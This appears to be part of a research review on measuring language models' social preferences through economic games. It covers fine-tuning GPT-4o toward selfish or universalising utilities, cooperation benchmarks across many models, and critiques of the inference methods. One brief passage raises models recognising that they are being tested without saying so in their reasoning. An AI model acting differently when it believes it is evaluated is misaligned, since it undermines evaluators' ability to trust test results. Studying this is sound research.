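Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked answers instead of rewards. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, by then an older OpenAI model, on 400 sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas each. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other the utility of *homo moralis*, which here gave a weight of k = 0.5 to what would happen if both players used its plan. They had first tried describing the model as self-interested or moral in the prompt, but both descriptions produced high levels of cooperation that varied little with the payoffs.

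Each training example gave the payoffs, a calculation and a plan covering the first move and both responses. The calculations assumed that other players cooperate 33% of the time as first movers and, as second movers, 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. These percentages are the averages of what van Leeuwen and Alger's human participants said they expected, not the rates at which the participants cooperated. In one example for the selfish version, R = 81, S = 34, T = 90 and P = 38. Cooperating first has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, and defecting first has one of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The selfish plan is therefore to cooperate as first mover but always defect as second mover.

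The researchers also used diagnostic games in training. For 80% of the examples, they kept only payoffs at which the best plan under the target utility differed from the best plans under its rivals, which included pure altruism and inequality aversion. They chose the payoffs for the other 20% at random. This prevents a model from doing well in training by learning a rival motive, at least if the list of rivals is complete.

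They tested both versions on the 18 games from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. Each model played every game 50 times and also stated what it expected others to do. The table compares the selfish version's average choices with those that would maximize its own expected payoff, given those expectations.

| Choice | Selfish recommendation | Selfish-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Never | 100% |
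| Cooperate with a cooperator | Never | 0% |
| Cooperate with a defector | Never | 0% |
| Give back in the trust game | Never | 55% |
| Accept an unequal offer in the ultimatum game | Always | 56% |

The first row shows a clear failure. In the game with R = 45, S = 10, T = 90 and P = 15, the model's stated beliefs imply an expected payoff of about 28 from cooperating first and 50 from defecting, yet it always cooperated. Even with the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the selfish choice in only one of the six games. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of training examples caused this. To distinguish selfishness from a dislike of falling behind, they included many games in which a selfish player should cooperate first, and the model may have learned to cooperate first in every game.

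A habit of defecting could also explain the apparent successes in the next two rows. A selfish second mover defects in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so the correct response was the same in all 400 training examples, and the model could learn it without comparing payoffs. In the trust game, the second mover faces the same choice between R and T after the other player has invested. The model gave money back more than half the time in this game. It gave money back in 77% of plays when keeping it would have left the investor with 10, and in 33% when keeping it would have left her with 20. That looks more like concern for the investor than selfishness.

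The results from the ultimatum games are even harder to explain. When the proposer offered 15 and kept 85, the selfish version rejected the offer every time and the universalising version rejected it 98% of the time, although rejecting left each player with only 10. About four in five of the human participants accepted. GPT-4o accepted this offer in 54% of plays before the extra training, so both kinds of training made it less likely to accept an offer that selfish, utilitarian and universalising players would all accept.

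### A universaliser that behaves like a reciprocator

The universalising version did better, and it seemed to respond to payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. It cooperated every time in five of the six games but only 32% of the time in the other, where one-sided defection raises the total payoff. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not cooperate blindly.

A calculation that the paper does not set out gives a less favourable result. It uses the stated beliefs to find the plan that maximises the utility of *homo moralis* at k = 0.5 in each game. Each plan lists the first move, the response to a cooperator and the response to a defector.

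| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Plan the trained utility recommends | How often the model cooperated at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 10, 90, 15 | Defect, defect, cooperate | 90%, 32%, 38% |
| 55, 10, 90, 20 | Cooperate, defect, defect | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| The other four games | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 100%, 100%, 0% |

The second row is the most informative. Each player averages 55 if both return cooperation and 50 if both exploit a cooperator, so returning cooperation is worth 5 when both use the same plan. But the model expected 90% of first movers to cooperate, so exploiting them would have raised its actual payoff by 35 in 45% of plays, an average gain of 15.75. At k = 0.5 this gain clearly outweighs the benefit of returning cooperation, which is correct only if k is above about 0.76, yet the model returned cooperation every time.

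In the other four games, the trained utility and the reciprocity rule recommend the same responses, and the model's responses matched both. In the two games where the recommendations differ, the model followed reciprocity in one, and its responses fell between the two recommendations in the other. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned to reciprocate but made exceptions when the payoffs were extreme. Lu and colleagues do not name reciprocity among the rival motives they screened out of the training examples, so many of those examples may have rewarded it.

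The first row is less decisive. Under the beliefs used in training, the plan in the table is almost tied with cooperating first and always defecting as second mover, which is closer to what the model usually did. Opening with defection is clearly better only under the model's own stated beliefs, in which half of defections are met with cooperation.

### Recovering the trained parameters

Lu and colleagues also fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to the models' choices. This checks the estimation method in a way no human experiment can, because the intended parameter values are known. As before, g is the dislike of being behind, b the dislike of being ahead and k the weight on universalising.

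| | Intended g, b, k | Estimated g, b, k |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish-trained model | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03, 0.22, 0.17 |
| Universalising-trained model | 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.01, 0.44, 0.41 |

The two models' estimated k values are in the right order, and 0.41 is reasonably close to 0.5. But the selfish model's k should have been zero, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training moved it in the wrong direction. They suggest that k is hard to estimate when a model expects others to behave as it does, because actual and universalised payoffs are then nearly the same. They also mention the small amount of training data.

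The values of b are further off. Neither model was trained to care about being ahead, yet the universalising version's estimate is 0.44. The untrained model's was 0.61, so the extra training may have weakened an existing tendency without removing it. This tendency could also explain the model's choices in the second row of the previous table, since a player with a b of 0.44 has a strong reason not to exploit a cooperator. An analyst who didn't know how the model had been trained would probably describe it as a roughly equal mixture of universalising and a dislike of being ahead.

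Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated k at 0.10 for their participants as a whole, which is lower than the 0.17 estimated for a model trained to have a k of zero. This suggests that a small positive k is weak evidence of universalising. It doesn't show that the human estimate is wrong, because the model may have failed to become selfish, and the method may suit people's choices better. A simulated player that chose by the selfish formula with some random error would provide a cleaner check, because its objective would be certain and any positive k would have to come from the estimation.

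### Prices and cars

The two versions also behave differently in games they were not trained on. Lu and colleagues put them in a repeated duopoly, using some prompts that emphasised competition and others that implicitly encouraged collusion. Under the competitive prompts, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the universalising version charged significantly less. Under the prompts that encouraged collusion, both charged more than the competitive price, but the universalising version still charged less than the selfish one.

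Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may lead to more competitive behaviour. The utility they trained on predicts the opposite, because universalising over the two firms alone leads to collusion, as in the duopoly analysed earlier. If the universalising version charged less because it cared about customers, that concern must have come from something other than the utility, perhaps from a broader idea of moral behaviour that GPT-4o already had and the training activated. The two kinds of training had different effects on prices, but this does not show that the universalising version was applying its trained utility.

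The results on self-driving cars fit the training better. Both versions approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians. The selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when the passengers might be members of its own family, while the universalising version's answers stayed the same. Here the selfish and moral objectives conflict only when the buyer has something to lose, so the question about buying is the one that separates them.

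### Public goods games as training

If a model trained on one Prisoner's Dilemma tends to learn a habit, the choice of training game matters as much as the choice of test. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, compares several kinds of game and reports that training a language model only on numerical games with several players, without any moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with no obvious connection to the games. The effect carried over only from repeated public goods games, not from pairwise reciprocity games. The training environment's complexity also had to match the model's capability.

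One possible explanation is that pairwise games are easier to solve by a shortcut. A player with one partner can often do well by copying that partner's last move, whatever the payoffs are. In a group, some partners may contribute while others don't, so there is no single move to copy. A researcher could test this by training agents on pairwise games with widely varying payoffs, including some in which copying the partner earns little moral reward. If the training carried over to groups, the shortcut would be a better explanation than the number of players.

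A reduction in harmful actions also does not show what the model learned. A full-welfare maximiser would avoid most such actions, but so would a follower of the no-harm rule or a model that had merely become reluctant to act. Only the full-welfare maximiser would take an action that harms one person slightly and helps others much more. To distinguish the other two, the researcher could offer a harmless action that benefits someone, which the reluctant model might still decline.

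## Tests of language models whose objective is unknown

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial language model's training rewarded, so researchers can only infer which objective fits its choices, as they do with human participants. Unlike in human studies, they can give the same model thousands of games, each in a new conversation so that earlier games don't influence later ones. But a model's choices can also depend on wording, the order of the options and other details that wouldn't matter to a player with a fixed objective.

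### High-stakes dilemmas told as stories

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on all 1,535 scenarios in their benchmark, which is based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The story describes the outcomes in words and never names the game. Each model chose once for each side, and the researchers counted a success only if the two choices together produced the largest total payoff. By this measure, the models succeeded in 61% of scenarios.

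| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% (Qwen3 30B) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro) |
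| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% (GPT-5 Nano) | 68% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% (two models) | 100% (13 models) |

In No Conflict, the same action is best for both players whatever the other does, so the game only tests whether a model has understood the question.

This scoring makes the models look less cooperative than they are, because a pair of choices counts as cooperative only if both are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated on both sides in 47% of cases and defected on both in 32%. In nearly all the rest they cooperated on one side only, so they cooperated in about 57% of individual choices. Both sides rank the outcomes the same way, so a player with a fixed objective and fixed expectations would usually make the same choice on each. Chance explains only part of the inconsistency. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 278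 scenarios, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that model and scenario.

### What a high score can show

Besides total payoff, the researchers scored the choices by two other measures of welfare. One is the payoff of the worse-off player. The other is the product of the two players' gains over their worst possible payoffs, which favours large, even gains. All three measures give the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios and differ only in Chicken. A model with a high score may therefore be maximising the total, protecting the worse-off player or choosing a fair compromise.

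A model that cooperates may also be following a rule. In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 2R is larger than T + S, usually by a wide margin, so a utilitarian who expects cooperation will cooperate. In the stories, cooperating is usually also the respectable choice, such as when it means reporting a data breach or obtaining proper consent from patients. A model that ignored the payoffs and always cooperated would achieve the largest total in every Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt and in about 94% of the Chicken scenarios, failing in only about 23 of the 1,186 scenarios based on the three games.

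The Chicken results for Claude 4.5 Opus show the problem. It swerved on both sides in 97% of scenarios and achieved the largest total in 92%. If it swerved without regard to the totals, we would expect about 97% × 94% = 91%. But a utilitarian might do the same, because she must choose without knowing what the other driver will do. For example, with R = 4, S = −1, T = 10 and P = −10, the total is largest when only one driver swerves, yet a utilitarian swerves unless she thinks the probability that the other driver will swerve is above 29/30.

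A follow-up experiment comes closer to showing how models respond to a known cooperator. Six models were told that the other side had either announced the cooperative action or signed a binding contract to take it. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% after announcements and to 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to swerve often kept going. A follower of the unconditional rule would still swerve. A selfish player would keep going, but so might a utilitarian in the 39% of scenarios where the total payoff is at least as large when only one driver swerves as when both do. Counting how often the models kept going in the other 61% could distinguish the selfish player from the utilitarian.

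Different payoffs would separate the objectives better. The benchmark covers only six of the twelve symmetric games and omits Deadlock, which can separate a utilitarian from a follower of the unconditional rule. Cobben and colleagues regard the six omitted games as variations on the same tensions. A Deadlock scenario would need a story in which a norm requires the action that lowers the total, such as keeping a promise that no longer benefits anyone. Alternatively, the researchers could raise T in their Prisoner's Dilemmas until T + S exceeds 2R, and tell the model that the other side has already cooperated. Only a rule follower would then cooperate. In either case they would have to state the payoffs, because a phrase like "a decisive edge" doesn't specify which total is larger.

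### When the payoffs are visible

Stating payoffs as numbers can change a model's choices. When the researchers added numbers to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of results with the largest total fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. Nash accuracy, the share of results that are an equilibrium, rose by 7.7 points. The success rate fell by 15 to 30 points for some models, including the GPT-5 models, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

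Removing the stories had a much larger effect. When the models saw only the payoffs and two actions called A and B, their mean Nash accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from about 0.29 to 0.912. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had cooperated on both sides in 98% of the stories, defected on both sides almost every time. It still achieved the largest total payoff in 94% of the Chicken games and 90% of the Stag Hunts without stories, but a selfish player could do the same if she feared a crash in Chicken and expected her partner to hunt the stag in Stag Hunt.

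These results suggest that the models are selfish by default and that the stories make them behave better, but a player who maximises everyone's welfare, including outsiders', could make the same choices. She could cooperate in the story because limiting autonomous weapons also protects people whose payoffs are not in the matrix. The points in a bare matrix may benefit nobody, so she could be indifferent there and might simply give the textbook answer. An experimenter could test this by keeping the matrix bare but telling the model that each player's points will buy meals for a different family.

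Cobben and colleagues also asked the models to recommend an action to someone facing the dilemma. A model that recommends defecting may be serving that person's interests, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own behalf.

### Norms that conflict with payoffs

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested how much a norm changes models' choices when following it pays less. Nine models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated two-player public goods game, each in a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, rival AI developers can violate their users' privacy. In the third, rival manufacturers can make a cleaning product in a way that harms the environment.

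The prompts did not give the models an explicit goal. Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. In half of the conditions, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated, or the average share of its endowment that it contributed.

| Model | Morality score, neutral | Morality score, moral contexts | Match with opponent's last move, moral contexts |
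|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% |

All nine models scored higher in the moral contexts and lower when the game could end early. Concern for outsiders could explain the higher scores in the privacy and environmental versions, but not in the contract version, where a false report harms only the partner. Most models scored highest in the contract version, which suggests that they were responding to a norm of honesty or to their relationship with the partner. Backmann and colleagues point out that the contract version is also the only moral context in which the players are partners rather than competitors.

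The payoffs may explain some of the difference between contexts. Most models scored lowest in the privacy game. If 100 users are available in that game, each developer gets 50 when both respect privacy and 30 when neither does. If only one violates it, that developer gets 75 and the other gets 25. T + S therefore equals 2R, so a pair-welfare maximiser facing a developer who respects privacy has no preference between respecting and violating it.

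Testing against both opponents helps to separate the rules, because a model that always makes the same choice matches its opponent's last move half the time, while one that strictly follows the reciprocity rule matches it every time after the first round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 76% of the time in the moral contexts, the highest rate of the nine models, so reciprocity explains more of its behaviour than of the others'. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more often but responded much less to its opponent's moves.

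The study can't distinguish a utilitarian from someone who keeps to the contract, because its public goods game multiplies contributions by more than 1, so both would contribute. A multiplier below 1 would separate them. For example, if administrative costs consumed a fifth of the pooled earnings, a utilitarian would conceal her earnings, but a partner who keeps her word would still report hers.

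### Last rounds and responses to defection

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models on 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The payoffs of the basic Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) put it in the middle region, so the overall cooperation rate can't separate a utilitarian from a follower of the unconditional rule. The models' responses to defection and their choices in the last of ten rounds are more informative.

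| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano behaved like a selfish player who expects nothing from cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a selfish player with foresight. It cooperated in more than half of its choices in each of the first nine rounds, then stopped when defection could no longer be punished. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round too, so Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake.

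The reciprocity rule explains the Claude result at least as well. If about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth round, its usual responses would produce a last-round cooperation rate of 57%. A follower of the unconditional rule would not defect against defectors 95% of the time. A utilitarian might punish defection this way early in a repeated game, to teach the other player to cooperate, but would have no such reason in the last round. Splitting the last-round choices by the opponent's previous move would therefore separate utilitarians from reciprocators.

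Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, cooperating after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections. A utilitarian would also cooperate more often after defections if T + S were larger than 2R, but the difference would be much larger. Pooling the ten games may also explain part of the pattern. One of them is the El Farol bar problem, in which people enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded, so the best action for the group depends on how many others go.

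Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and against fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models faced only fixed strategies and played each game once per opponent. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do, so some of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and frontier models may come from the difference in opponents. The number of trials is unclear because Affonso gives a total of 51,906 but gives 54,560 for the design of the sixteen-model group alone.

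The results may not hold for later models either. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive generations of Google's.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Even a model with a clear objective may miscalculate or fail to plan ahead, and its mistakes can look like a different motive. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address this by estimating preferences and errors from the same choices. They assume that a model values an outcome at

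m[(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × gap + v × environmental outcome,

where the gap is the difference between the two payoffs and m, v and the absolute size of e add up to 1. A selfish player has m = 1 and a = 0, while a pair-welfare maximiser has m = 1 and a = 1/2.

For any set of weights, the researchers calculate the value Q of each action, including its effect on later rounds. The model then chooses an action with probability proportional to

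exp(βQ + bL),

where L is 1 if the action repeats the model's last one and 0 otherwise. A high β means fewer mistakes, like a low λ in van Leeuwen and Alger's model, and a positive b means that it tends to repeat itself. Further parameters allow it to discount later rounds, look only one round ahead or sometimes choose at random. The researchers then work out which combinations of weights and errors make the observed choices likely. A low contribution might show little concern for the partner or a failure to foresee later benefits, and this method leaves both explanations open until other choices favour one of them.

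One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 500 scenarios in each of three games: a public goods game, a threshold game in which low contributions risk a loss, and a game about harvesting a shared resource. The prompt disclosed the rule the partner would follow, which largely removes the problem of not knowing what a model expects its partner to do. The same models completed 15 sets of one-off choices, many of which were versions of instruments used to measure social value orientation in people.

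When the prompt specified no preferences, all three models had an estimated a of about 1/2 in the one-off choices but close to zero in every game. In the games, they also gave much less weight to the environment. Each model therefore looks roughly utilitarian in the one-off choices and mostly selfish in the games. In the last round of every game, the models also earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted. Estimates from one game still helped predict choices in another, so the games do seem to measure something stable.

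The method can distinguish selfishness from concern for joint welfare, but it has no term for following a rule. It would probably classify a model that always contributed everything as an altruistic one that tends to repeat its choices. The scenarios seem varied enough to support such a term, because the two players' returns often differ. Suppose each token a player contributes costs her 0.5 and gives her partner 0.7. If the experimenter then multiplies her earnings by 4/3 and her partner's by 2/3, each token costs her about 0.67 and gives her partner about 0.47. A player who maximises joint welfare would stop contributing at that point, while one following a rule to contribute would continue.

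### Recognition, order, labels and instructions

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may recognise the game and repeat the standard answer. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the games, GPT-5.1 was right 96.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 97.3%. However, models that recognise the games about equally well can still play differently. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified the games almost as well as Gemini 3 Flash, but it cooperated on both sides in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash.

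The models' defection with bare payoffs is also unlikely to come from memorising one famous matrix, because the researchers used payoffs from 490 scenarios. The models may still have recognised the ordering T > R > P > S. An experimenter could check by swapping R and T in the familiar 3, 0, 5, 1 matrix, which turns it into a Stag Hunt, and telling the model that the other player has cooperated. Selfish, utilitarian and rule-following players would all cooperate, so a model that defected would probably be repeating a memorised answer.

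A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 samples of written reasoning for signs of this, and it found them in only nine. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

The order of the options also matters. In the Coordination scenarios, where the players only have to choose the same option, shuffling the order reduced success by 10.5 points on average and by 21 points for Qwen3 30B. Choosing the first option makes sense in that game because it gives both players something to coordinate on, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would be an error. Affonso controlled for this by randomising the order and by naming the actions with a random one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F. These controls stop order and labels from favouring one action overall, but they don't make the model consider the payoffs,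 so a model that always picked the first option would still cooperate half the time and appear to have mixed motives.

Backmann and colleagues used moral descriptions instead of neutral labels. To check whether the wording mattered, they tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two conditions. Changing the wording while keeping the norm changed the morality score by only 1.8 points on average, whereas adding a norm to a neutral game raised GPT-4o's score by 48 points.

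The goal stated in the prompt is the hardest influence to remove. Abels and colleagues gave their models 23 descriptions of what to value and compared the estimated weights with the intended ones. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. When a description implied complete selfishness (a = 0), the average estimate was 0.05, and when it implied complete altruism (a = 1), it was 0.93. The method can therefore detect large differences in preferences, but a few sentences can also move a model from almost complete selfishness to almost complete altruism.

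Advice has a similar effect. In Cobben and colleagues' follow-up experiment, telling models that a trusted mediator recommended the cooperative action raised the success rate by 31 points, more than any other change they tried. The models may have come to expect the other side to cooperate, or they may have just followed the advice.

Backmann and colleagues stated no goal, which avoids testing obedience directly, but the model may still infer a goal from its role. A chief executive, for example, is normally expected to pursue profit. Affonso planned to compare different stated goals but did not do so on a large scale. A fuller test would run each game with no stated goal, with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and with an instruction to maximise the total payoff. If the model follows both instructions accurately, it can work out what each objective requires, so its choices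 without a stated goal are better evidence of what it does by default.
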